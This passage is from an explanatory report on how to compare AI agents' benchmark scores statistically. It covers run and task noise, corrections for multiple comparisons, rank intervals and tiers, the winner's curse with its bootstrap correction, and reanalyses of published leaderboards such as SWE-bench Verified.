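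Raising the resource limit to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4. The agent could now succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each.

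Giving every agent the same limits makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking may still depend on those limits. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and use much less memory.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. This threshold is a judgement based mostly on its own models and two benchmarks. It is also lenient, because with one run on each of 500 tasks, a lead of more than 3 points can be indistinguishable from chance even if the machines were identical.

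### Where the experiments agree, and the limits of one task or benchmark

Smaller experiments on other benchmarks have also found run noise of around a point or more. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two evaluations of the same trained model, with scores 0.3 to 3.7 points apart on most benchmarks but about 11 points apart on one with 50 tasks. The 11-point gap is unsurprising with so few tasks, since agent A's run noise would typically put two passes through its 50 tasks about 8 points apart.

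A human or model grader can also add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points when two agents repeated all their tasks three times. When a language model graded fixed transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. The paper concludes that neither source of noise changes the ranking, but three repeats with two models are weak evidence for that. Its averages imply that the two models tied at about 41.5% in one of the three gradings.

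In all these experiments, large gaps between agents persist across repeated runs more often than small ones. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs run faster, reports scores for eight agents in three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. The agents in third and fourth place swapped once, and those in fifth to seventh place, whose average scores were within 3 points of one another, kept changing order.

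The flight experiment has 52 runs per pairing but only one task, so it can't show how the pairings would rank on other work. Even a small change to that task made the measured effects much smaller. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the delivered programs and tested them on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. The spread between pairing averages fell from 0.0095 to 0.0021, and the gain from keeping the best of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022.

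Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents that solved between 16% and 64% of 500 tasks, all from one benchmark. Their estimate that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs may not hold for stronger agents. If an agent passes 95% of 500 independent tasks, its run noise can't exceed √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or about 1 point, so four runs of each agent would be enough to detect that difference on the same fixed list of tasks. Longer tasks could be noisier, since an early difference between two runs has more time to grow. Many commercial agents shorten or summarise their history on long tasks, but neither scaffold in the study did this, and its effect on run noise remains to be measured.

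## The theory of comparing many agents at once

Thirty agents form 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs. If all thirty are equally good, an evaluator who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect 0.05 × 435, or about 22, false positives. If the agents' scores are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 98%. False positives tend to come in groups, because an agent that happens to do well on these tasks will look better than several others. This makes the number of false positives vary more from one evaluation to the next, but the average is still about 22.

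### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the evaluator compares five new agents with her current one and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, she would declare four differences real.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with five tests, each p-value must be at most 0.01 to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive across the five tests, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 5%.

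*Holm's method* controls the same error rate but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why this works, suppose k of the m null hypotheses are true. The method can reject at most the m − k false ones before it first rejects a true one, so its threshold at that point is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k true nulls to have a p-value of 0.05/k or less, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Both methods are valid even when the tests are not independent, and Holm's never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni.

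The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of declared differences that are not real. With m comparisons, it compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values real. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence.

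| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, real | 0.010, real | 0.010, real |
| 0.012 | 0.010, unresolved | 0.0125, real | 0.020, real |
| 0.020 | 0.010, unresolved | 0.0167, unresolved | 0.030, real |
| 0.045 | 0.010, unresolved | not reached | 0.040, unresolved |
| 0.30 | 0.010, unresolved | not reached | 0.050, unresolved |

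Benjamini-Hochberg suits an evaluator drawing up a shortlist for further testing who can accept that about one in 20 of the declared differences may be false. Holm's method is better for a published list in which any error would be embarrassing. If all the agents are equal, every declared difference is false, so Benjamini-Hochberg also limits the chance of declaring any difference to 5%.

### Which comparisons to count

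The correction depends on the *family*, the set of comparisons the error rate must cover. With 30 agents, the family contains one comparison if the evaluator chose a single pair before seeing any results, 29 if she compares every other agent with the one she uses now, and 435 if she compares all pairs. The Bonferroni thresholds for these families are 0.05, 0.0017 and 0.00011.

Kotawala puts the stricter threshold into the sample-size formula to find how many more tasks a larger family of comparisons requires. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power at 20% discordance takes about 620 tasks for one named pair, 1,250 for the family of 29 comparisons and 1,740 for all 435 pairs. Testing every pair therefore takes less than three times as many tasks as testing one.

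Testing only neighbours on the leaderboard also gives 29 comparisons, but it is safer to correct for all 435 pairs, because the scores determine which agents are neighbours and any pair could have ended up side by side. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about software for comparing language models, follows this rule for nine models with published scores on 14,042 exam questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours are not significant, although each of the three has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03.

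Correcting for 36 pairs instead of eight made no difference here. The other 33 gaps were so clear that they passed Holm's method first, which left the last three with the same thresholds as in a family of eight. Adding comparisons with clear differences barely makes Holm's method stricter, but it always makes Bonferroni stricter.

Large families of comparisons can also require more computation. Chandrahas calculates p-values by randomly shuffling the results, and with R shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1). With 1,000 shuffles and 435 pairs, that minimum is far above the first Holm threshold, so no difference could be significant.

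An evaluator can test whether the top-scoring agent is really the best by comparing it with the runner-up. This test needs no extra correction for the number of agents, at least if the scores are independent and have equal standard errors. A false positive is most likely when exactly two agents tie for best and the rest are far behind, and the ordinary test already allows for that case. Having more equally good agents makes a large lead less likely. With a standard error of 6.5 points, the winner of two equally good agents leads by 7.3 points on average, while the winner of ten leads the runner-up by 3.5.

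### Comparisons with the best

A buyer may also want to know which agents she can rule out. The statistician Jason Hsu developed *multiple comparisons with the best* for this purpose. If any of the other nine agents outscores the one that is truly best, it does so by luck. The evaluator can calculate a margin, d, such that in 95% of evaluations none of the nine outscores the best agent by more than d. She doesn't know which agent is best, so she applies the same margin to all ten and drops any that scores more than d below the top score.

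The best agent passes this test at least 95% of the time. She doesn't need to correct for applying the margin ten times, because the only possible mistake is dropping the best agent. Hsu's full method also gives an interval for how far each agent is from the best of the others.

For ten independent scores, each with standard error s, d is 2.42 × √2 × s, or 3.42s. To declare a difference between any two of the ten, an evaluator needs a gap of 4.47s.

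These multiples assume that the agents' scores are independent. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that allow for correlation, and the guide to the related software, *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), describes a bootstrap for this. The evaluator estimates the variances and correlations of the ten scores, and a computer draws thousands of sets of ten random errors with those variances and correlations. In each set, the computer divides the difference between every two errors by that pair's standard error and records the largest result, ignoring signs. The evaluator then replaces 1.96 in all 45 intervals with the 95th percentile of these maxima. Together, the intervals all contain their true differences in about 95% of evaluations.

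Correlation between agents' scores reduces the standard error of each difference, as in any paired comparison. It also lowers the multiplier if some agents are near-copies of one another, because their comparisons with a third agent largely repeat the same information. For ten unrelated agents, the multiplier is 3.16, only slightly below Bonferroni's 3.26.

| Gap needed among ten agents on 50 tasks | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.54 |
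|---|---|---|
| To separate one pair named in advance | 18 points | 12 points |
| To rule an agent out as the best | 22 points | 15 points |
| To separate any of the 45 pairs | 29 points | 20 points |

The bootstrap relies on approximately normal errors, so Holm's method with exact p-values is safer on 50 tasks with few discordant results. When each voter picks one favourite from several agents, the voters who chose either agent A or agent B act like discordant tasks in a comparison of the two. Chetverikov and colleagues describe an exact test on these votes that, combined with Holm's method, gives valid results for any number of voters.

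### Rank intervals

Suppose three of the ten agents are significantly better than A and two are significantly worse. If those five results are correct, A can't rank above fourth or below eighth. The general formula for a rank interval is:

highest possible position = 1 + number of agents significantly better

lowest possible position = number of agents − number significantly worse

The interval can miss the true position only if at least one of the counted differences is a false positive. Its error rate is therefore at most the family-wise error rate of the tests.

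*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds each agent's interval separately. For agent A, it applies Holm's method at the 2.5% level to nine tests of whether another agent is better than A, then again at 2.5% to nine tests of whether another agent is worse. This guarantees at least 95% coverage if the evaluator chose the agent in advance, but not if she chose it because it came first. To cover an agent chosen that way, or all ten ranks together, she needs simultaneous intervals, which correct for every pair.

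Another way to get a rank interval for A is to draw simultaneous intervals around all the scores and count those that lie entirely above or below A's. *Simultaneous Inference for Centre-Outward Rankings of Random Objects* (2026) proves that the resulting rank intervals are valid for score intervals of any width. But the method is inefficient. With ten agents on 50 tasks, two score intervals separate only when the scores are about 36 points apart, and correlation between the agents hardly reduces that gap.

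Many evaluators instead resample the tasks, rank the agents again each time, and use the middle 95% of each agent's ranks as its interval. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, these intervals had 98% coverage when no agents were tied, but only 66% when some were. Their own intervals had at least 98% coverage in both cases. Resampling starts from the observed scores, so a chance gap between two equal agents carries over into every resample. The coverage criterion is also strict, because an interval for an agent in a ten-way tie counts as correct only if it includes all ten tied positions.

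Adding agents usually widens the intervals, because there are more possible ranks and the correction is stricter. Mogstad and colleagues ranked areas of the United States by how well children from poorer families do later in life. The intervals were narrow for the 50 most populous areas but much less informative when the ranking included every area.

Evaluators can also build rank intervals that disregard differences too small to matter. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the tests can check whether one model beats another by more than a margin, such as 2 points. An evaluator who chooses the margin after looking at the scores should test it on separate data. The width of the intervals also depends on what counts as a unit. In the paper's comparison of 15 models on a set of exam questions, each model had a single possible rank when every answer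 was a separate unit, but many intervals overlapped when the units were the 57 exam subjects.

Predicting an agent's rank on a new benchmark requires a *prediction interval*. To build one, Neuhof and Benjamini compute a rank interval on each existing benchmark, then take a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. This assumes that the old and new benchmarks are random draws from the same population. With ten benchmarks and a 95% rank interval on each, the method can guarantee at most about 77% coverage.

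### Tiers

Leaderboards often group agents into tiers to avoid implying that every difference in rank is real. But "not significantly different" is not transitive. Suppose agents V, W, X, Y and Z score 80%, 76%, 72%, 68% and 64%, and a difference must exceed 6 points to be significant. V and W are not significantly different, nor are W and X, but V is significantly better than X. Because of this, four reasonable rules for forming tiers group these agents in four different ways.

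| Rule for forming tiers | Result |
|---|---|
| Add an agent if it is not significantly worse than the one just above it | VWXYZ |
| Starting at the top, add an agent if it is not significantly worse than the tier's best | VW, XY, Z |
| Starting at the bottom, add an agent if it is not significantly better than the tier's worst | V, WX, YZ |
| Starting at the top, add an agent if its rank interval shares a position with all the others in the tier | VWX, YZ |

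Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use the last rule because it prevents a long chain of overlaps from putting every agent in one tier. They prove that it finds the correct tiers, given enough tasks, if the agents form groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between groups. No such groups exist when abilities are evenly spaced, as in this example. V and X share a tier because both could be second, even though V is significantly better than X.

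The tiers also depend on the confidence level of the rank intervals. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the first tier grew from 13 agents with 80% intervals to 29 with 99% intervals. For a buyer, the set of agents that could be the best is more useful than a tier, and it has a clear error rate.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose all ten agents have a true pass rate of 70%, their results are independent, and each attempts 50 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 6.5 points. The highest score is below some value x only if all ten scores are, so the probability of that is the tenth power of the probability for one score. For ten draws from a bell curve, this gives an average maximum of 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's curse therefore adds an average of about 1.54 × 6.5 = 10 points to the top score, bringing it to about 80%.

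The overstatement is 3.7 points with two equal agents, 13 with 30 and 16 with 100. Picking the top scorer also makes its error bar less reliable. The usual 95% interval for a single agent misses by lying entirely above the true value about 2.5% of the time. With ten equal agents, the winner's interval misses this way whenever any of the ten scores is high enough to cause it, so the interval contains the true 70% only about 78% of the time.

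Correlation reduces the overstatement. If a sample happens to contain easy tasks, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any one agent to win. Only the part of the error that the agents don't share affects the order. If every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of that part is s√(1 − ρ), so the overstatement is

1.54 × s × √(1 − ρ)

With A and B's correlation of 0.54, the average overstatement of the winner's score falls from 10 points to 6.8. Real differences between agents also reduce it. Xu and colleagues give an example with two independent agents on 500 tasks. If their true pass rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse agent wins 43% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, the average overstatement is less than 0.01 points.

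The same selection lowers the scores at the bottom of the ranking, so the last of ten equal agents scores about 10 points too low. Reducing the winner's expected overstatement to 1 point would take about 5,000 tasks for ten equal, independent agents, or 2,300 with a correlation of 0.54.

### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement from the results themselves by resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. By default they draw m = N^0.9 tasks, rounded down, which is 33 for the evaluator's 50 tasks. Her steps would be:

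1. Draw 33 of the 50 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all ten agents' results on each drawn task. This preserves the correlation between agents.
2. Rank the agents on these 33 tasks. Subtract the winner's score on all 50 tasks from its score on the 33.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(33/50), or 0.81, because scores on 33 tasks are noisier than scores on 50.
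5. Subtract the result from the top score on the original leaderboard.

She can do the same for second place and every other position. Each correction applies to whichever agent holds that position, and the published order stays the same.

An ordinary bootstrap, which draws all 50 tasks each time, removes too little of the bias. The original winner starts every resample ahead because of its earlier luck, so the resamples are less competitive than the original contest. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes that head start matter less. For equal agents with normal errors, drawing m tasks from a set of N removes an expected share of 1/√(1 + m/N) of the bias. An ordinary bootstrap would remove about 7.1 of the 10 points, and drawing 33 tasks would remove 7.8.

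Even smaller resamples would remove more of the bias between equal agents but also hide real differences. In the example with pass rates of 50% and 60%, the score is already almost unbiased, but the default method subtracts 0.18 points from it, and using resamples of N^0.6 tasks subtracts 0.82 points.

The method assumes a fixed set of agents, independent tasks from one population, and scores between 0 and 1. It allows any correlation between agents on the same task. The proof that it removes the main part of the bias also assumes groups of exactly equal agents with clear gaps between the groups, and requires m/N to approach zero as the number of tasks, N, grows. With the default setting, m/N is still 0.66 at 50 tasks and 0.54 at 500, so the support for the method comes more from its performance in practice than from the proof.

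Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on a random half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the bias at rank 1 from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It made the bias larger on two benchmarks, both with a clear leader. It was also erratic on two benchmarks with 50 tasks, where each half had only 25. On one it subtracted 5.9 points when the bias was 4.4, and on the other it subtracted 4.6 when the bias was 7.8.

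They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with 173 agents whose true pass rates they knew. The table shows the average error in the winner's score and the root mean squared error, which also includes random variation.

| Correction to the winner's score | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
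| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |
| Shrinkage towards the average agent | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |

The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85% of the average error in the winner's score but only about a fifth of the root mean squared error. It corrects the score's tendency to be too high, but the score is still a noisy estimate from one set of tasks.

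### Testing the winner on fresh tasks

The evaluator can avoid the winner's curse by testing the chosen agent on 50 new bugs and reporting only the new score. Luck on the first 50 can affect which agent is chosen but not how it does on the new bugs, so the new score is unbiased. It has the usual standard error of 6.5 points, and she doesn't have to assume anything about ties or how far apart the agents are. At the median price for SWE-bench tasks, this would cost about $163, a tenth of the cost of testing all ten agents again.

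The new tasks have to be of the same kind as the old ones. If they are harder, the winner's score will fall for a reason unrelated to selection. Testing the runner-up on the same new tasks guards against this. It also compares two agents chosen in advance, so the comparison needs no correction for the other 44 pairs.

If she has no new tasks, she could choose an agent using 25 of the original 50 and score it on the other 25. But with only 25 tasks for each step, the standard error rises to 9.2 points for both the scores she chooses by and the final score, and she is more likely to pick a worse agent. The bootstrap uses all 50 tasks for the choice, so it is more attractive when tasks are scarce.

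### Whether to correct at all

Statisticians disagree about whether to use these corrections. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a well-known argument against them in 1990. One objection is that testing eight other agents doesn't change A's and B's results, so it seems odd that it should weaken the evidence about A and B. Another is that two people with the same results for A and B can reach different conclusions because they declared different families of comparisons.

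Corrections also make false negatives more common, which is a serious problem on small samples. A and B disagree on ten tasks, so the smallest p-value the exact test can give is 0.002, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011 for 45 pairs. The difference would not be significant even if A won all ten.

The main argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that people search for differences and report the ones they find. A p-value of 0.03 for a pair named in advance is moderately good evidence of a difference. But among ten equal, independent agents, the most different pair will have a p-value that low nearly half the time. Someone who reports that pair without mentioning the other 44 misleads readers about the strength of the evidence.

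A correction for multiple comparisons makes sense when the results determine which comparisons to report, but not for a comparison that the evaluator planned and would have reported anyway. A buyer who must pick one of several agents with the same price doesn't need a significance test, because the agent with the highest score is her best guess even if its lead is not statistically significant.

Hierarchical shrinkage offers an alternative to stricter thresholds. Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that it usually removes the need for corrections. The hierarchical model works for agents as it does for repositories, moving each score towards the average:

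estimate = average + (score − average) × (true variance / (true variance + SE²))

Suppose the ten agents average 60% and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With a standard error of 6.5 points, the multiplier is 25/(25 + 42), or 0.37. A's 70% becomes 63.7%, B's 66% becomes 62.2%, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1.5. If the ten scores vary no more than chance alone would predict, the estimated true variance is zero and all ten agents get the same estimate. (This version assumes independent errors. When agents share tasks, the gaps contain less noise and should shrink less.)

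If the model is right, choosing the agent with the highest estimate adds no bias, because each estimate is already the average true pass rate of agents with that score. Adding agents also helps, because it shows more accurately how much true pass rates vary, whereas a Bonferroni threshold only gets stricter.

Choosing the distribution is difficult. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, shrinkage removed only 22% of the winner's bias, probably in part because they fitted one distribution to all 173 agents, many of which were weak. The weak agents' low scores made the true variance large, so the model barely moved the leaders' scores, even though the leaders were close together and luck largely determined which came first. The model also ignored the correlation between agents. A distribution that fits the top of the field more closely might do better, but the evaluator can't simply drop the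 weaker agents after seeing the results, because that would be another selection based on noisy scores.

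## Surveys of what published evaluations report

Most papers that introduce a language-model benchmark compare models without reporting uncertainty. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of these papers and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The survey began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A hand check of 50 papers found that the automatic screening had wrongly dropped one of nine eligible papers. The 445 therefore probably include most of the eligible papers, and the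 main doubt about the 16% is how the reviewers classified them.

Reviewers answered an open question about the statistical methods each paper used to aggregate and compare its results, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into categories. Bean and colleagues don't list which categories make up the 16%, but a benchmark could evidently qualify without a formal test. Their worked example credits GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. They later describe the 16% as the share that "conducted any statistical testing", and Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* repeats this stronger version. The share that ran a significance test is at most 16% and probably lower.

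Pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on 68% of answers on average, but the published agreement figures omit the question about statistics. The review covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, not just those for agents, and excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Even when a paper reports an interval, its tasks may not be the random sample that the interval assumes. Only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks.

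None of this shows that the papers' conclusions were wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes this point about the 16% figure and adds that many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support strong claims. Some comparisons hardly need that analysis because the gap is so large. For example, the abstract of *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reports that humans answered 92% of the questions and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%, with no interval on either figure. Even on 100 questions, the interval for a score of 15% would be only about 7 points either way.

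### Agent benchmarks with and without intervals

In an appendix to *FLYAOC*, Zhang and colleagues say that five influential agent benchmarks (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) report scores without confidence intervals or significance tests. They attribute the omission to the cost of running agents and say that these papers typically emphasize large gaps and kinds of failure rather than claims that one agent is better than another.

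The surveys also describe two benchmarks that report more. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, reports how often an agent succeeds at the same task in every one of k attempts. This measures consistency, but it isn't an error bar, because an estimate from a few tasks has its own sampling error. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which presents a common framework for web-agent benchmarks, reports standard errors for success rates, computed with the simple formula. Its agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of 235 office tasks, with a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of ±6.2 points.

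Missing intervals matter more when scores are close. The GAIA leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues published gives each agent's accuracy and cost but no interval. One scaffold scored 64.8% with Claude Opus 4 at a cost of $666, and 64.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a cost of $122. The difference in accuracy is one question in 165. The leaderboard marks both agents as Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. With two fewer correct answers, the Opus agent would have lost that label.

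### One standard error or a 95% interval

Even when a publisher draws error bars, the reader has to find out what they show. Arawjo looked at how several AI companies and research organisations label their error bars and found that most showed one standard error or had no clear label. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the error bars on three coding benchmarks, including its own.

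| Published results | What the error bar shows | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym | One standard error | *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* |
| Google DeepMind's maths agents | One standard error | Arawjo |
| Epoch AI's interactive charts | One standard error, labelled in only two views | Arawjo |
| Scale AI's leaderboard | An unexplained "range" | Arawjo |
| Anthropic's recent benchmark results | A bootstrap "within problems", width not stated | Arawjo |
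| METR's time horizons | 95% confidence interval | Arawjo |
| FLYAOC | 95% interval from resampling genes | Zhang and colleagues |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 95% interval for the choice of tasks | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench | Run-to-run interval | Vrdoljak and colleagues |

When two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals just touch at a p-value of 0.006, and bars of one standard error just touch at a p-value of 0.16. Many readers treat two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference, but this rule is too strict for 95% intervals and too lax for bars of one standard error.

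Arawjo recommends 95% intervals by default, always labeled. He also favors bars that fade out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, because Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher found in 2014 experiments that people judged differences more accurately from fading bars than from hard-ended ones.

Anthropic's label is also ambiguous about which noise the bar includes. Taken literally, resampling within problems keeps the problems fixed and redraws only the attempts at each one, so the bar would include run noise but not task noise, whatever its width.

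### Task noise and run noise for the same agents

Vrdoljak and colleagues report both kinds of interval for seven models on 100 software tasks, which engineers wrote for the benchmark and which allow partial credit. Each model attempted every task five times in the same harness. The interval for the choice of tasks comes from the spread of the 100 task averages. For the run-to-run interval, they compute a total benchmark score for each of the five runs, divide the standard deviation of the five totals by √5, and multiply by 1.96.

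| Model | Score | 95% interval, choice of tasks | 95% interval, run to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | ±1.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | ±1.2 |

The choice of interval changes the conclusion about the top two, Opus 5.5 and Astra. Opus 5.5 is probably better on these 100 tasks, because their run-to-run intervals don't overlap and a test based on run noise alone gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the paired interval for its 3.6-point lead, which allows for the choice of tasks, runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points (p = 0.20), so their order on other tasks of this kind is unresolved.

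According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, the task intervals are two to ten times as wide as the run-to-run intervals. The upper end of that range comes entirely from Fable 5.1, whose run-to-run interval is ±0.4. For the other six models, the task intervals are 2.4 to 3.7 times as wide. The ±0.4 is hard to believe because Fable's scores varied more between attempts at the same task than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Over 500 independent runs, that much variation implies a run-to-run interval of at least ±1.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that the variation averages out across tasks, but the ±1.5 already allows for that. More likely, Fable's five totals happened to be close together, since a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is a very rough estimate.

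The run-to-run intervals are also narrow partly because each score averages five runs. The published figures imply that a single run of Opus 5.5 would have a run-to-run interval of roughly ±3 to 4 points. The choice of tasks accounts for about 4.3 points of the model's ±4.7-point interval, so the two sources of noise would be similar in size on a leaderboard that ran each agent once.

### What a reader needs to recompute a comparison

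A reader could recompute all these intervals from one file with a row for every run, including runs that crashed.

| Column in the file | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Agent, task and score | Paired differences, McNemar's test, rank intervals |
| Run number, with at least two runs on some tasks | Separating run noise from task noise |
| Cluster labels, such as repository, author or template | Clustered standard errors |
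| Status, such as finished, crashed, out of time or rerun | Rescoring missing runs under a different rule |

Readers can use task-by-task scores to make comparisons that the publisher didn't. Vrdoljak and colleagues treat Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as indistinguishable because the interval for their 1-point gap includes zero. But their published win counts show that Qwen scored higher on 64 tasks and DeepSeek on 32. Under the hypothesis that each model is equally likely to win a task, that split has a p-value of about 0.002, which stays below 0.05 even after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs of models. Qwen seems to win more often than DeepSeek but by smaller margins. Which model is preferable depends on whether the buyer cares about average credit or about how often one beats the other.

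Cluster labels matter most when a few sources supply many tasks. SWE-bench's original 2,294 issues come from only 12 projects. The 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE cover 87 projects, so clustering by project would change little. But only 17 engineers wrote those tasks, and each engineer also wrote the graders. If scores on tasks by the same engineer had a correlation of 0.1, the task intervals would have to be at least 20% wider. BrowserGym needs a label for the task template, because on some of its benchmarks the agent attempts several random variations of one template.

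How an evaluation scores missing runs can matter as much as the error bar. Zhang and colleagues score a failed or empty run as zero, which partly explains DeepSeek V3.2's low score on their benchmark. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) also counts a task as failed if the browser crashes or the network times out, although the agent may not be to blame. BrowserGym's software restarts tasks up to three times if they fail because of system errors.

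In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the researchers discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output length. They did this for 27 runs of Opus 5.5 and 55 of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but none of Astra's. Gemini had no valid run on one task, so its score is an average over 99 tasks. If Opus's 27 discarded runs had counted as zeros among its 500, and the runs that replaced them were about as good as its average, its score would have been about 3.6 points lower, which is its whole lead over Astra. Zero is the harshest possible rule, since an unfinished change might have earned partial credit. But a buyer who sets similar limits would have to accept those failures, and can work out their effect only if the publisher reports them.

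Vrdoljak and colleagues release 24 of their tasks with the results and keep the other 76 private so that developers can't train future models on them. An interval computed from 24 tasks is about twice as wide as one from all 100. The team could still publish the scores for all 100 tasks in a file that identifies each task and repository only by an arbitrary number. This would let readers check every comparison without giving future models anything to memorise.

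## Reanalyses of public agent leaderboards

SWE-bench publishes which tasks each submission passed, so anyone can check how much of its ranking the data support. Three audits in 2026 did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. All three found that the order of the top entries was largely unsettled, but their main figures look hard to reconcile. One audit could not distinguish the two entries in any of 29 neighbouring pairs, another could do so for 5 of the 45 pairs in the top ten, and the third put 13 entries in the leading tier.

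### Three audits of SWE-bench Verified

Liu and colleagues took the 134 submissions on the leaderboard on 30 July 2026 and applied McNemar's exact test to each pair of neighbours in the top thirty. None of the 29 differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Nor was there a significant difference between any two entries up to five places apart. Across all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differences were significant without correction and 41 with Holm's correction.

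The result for neighbours was almost inevitable. The first of the thirty entries passed 396 tasks and the last passed 352, so the 29 gaps between neighbours total only 44 tasks, with a median of one. Neighbours typically disagreed on 61 tasks, so the exact test required a split of at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17, for significance. At most two of the 29 gaps could have been that large. The finding therefore mainly shows how close together the scores at the top of the board are. The 194 significant differences are better evidence of how well 500 tasks can separate agents, since chance alone would produce only about 22.

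The same test finds many differences when agents' scores are further apart. SWE-bench's Test split has 2,294 tasks, and its 24 submissions range from 0.2% to 52.6%. Liu and colleagues found a significant difference in 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. The median gap was 42 tasks, which is significant if the two agents disagree on fewer than about 460 tasks. On the smaller Lite and Multimodal splits, with about 300 tasks each, they found no significant differences between neighbours.

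*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalyzes data from 2 June 2026, giving equal weight to each of the 12 code repositories that supply unequal shares of the 500 tasks. It calls a gap between two top-ten entries stable if the estimated gap is at least 2 points and the 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero. Of the 45 gaps, five met both conditions, one depended on the weighting, and 39 were unresolved. Simultaneous intervals, which account for all 45 comparisons, resolved none of the gaps.

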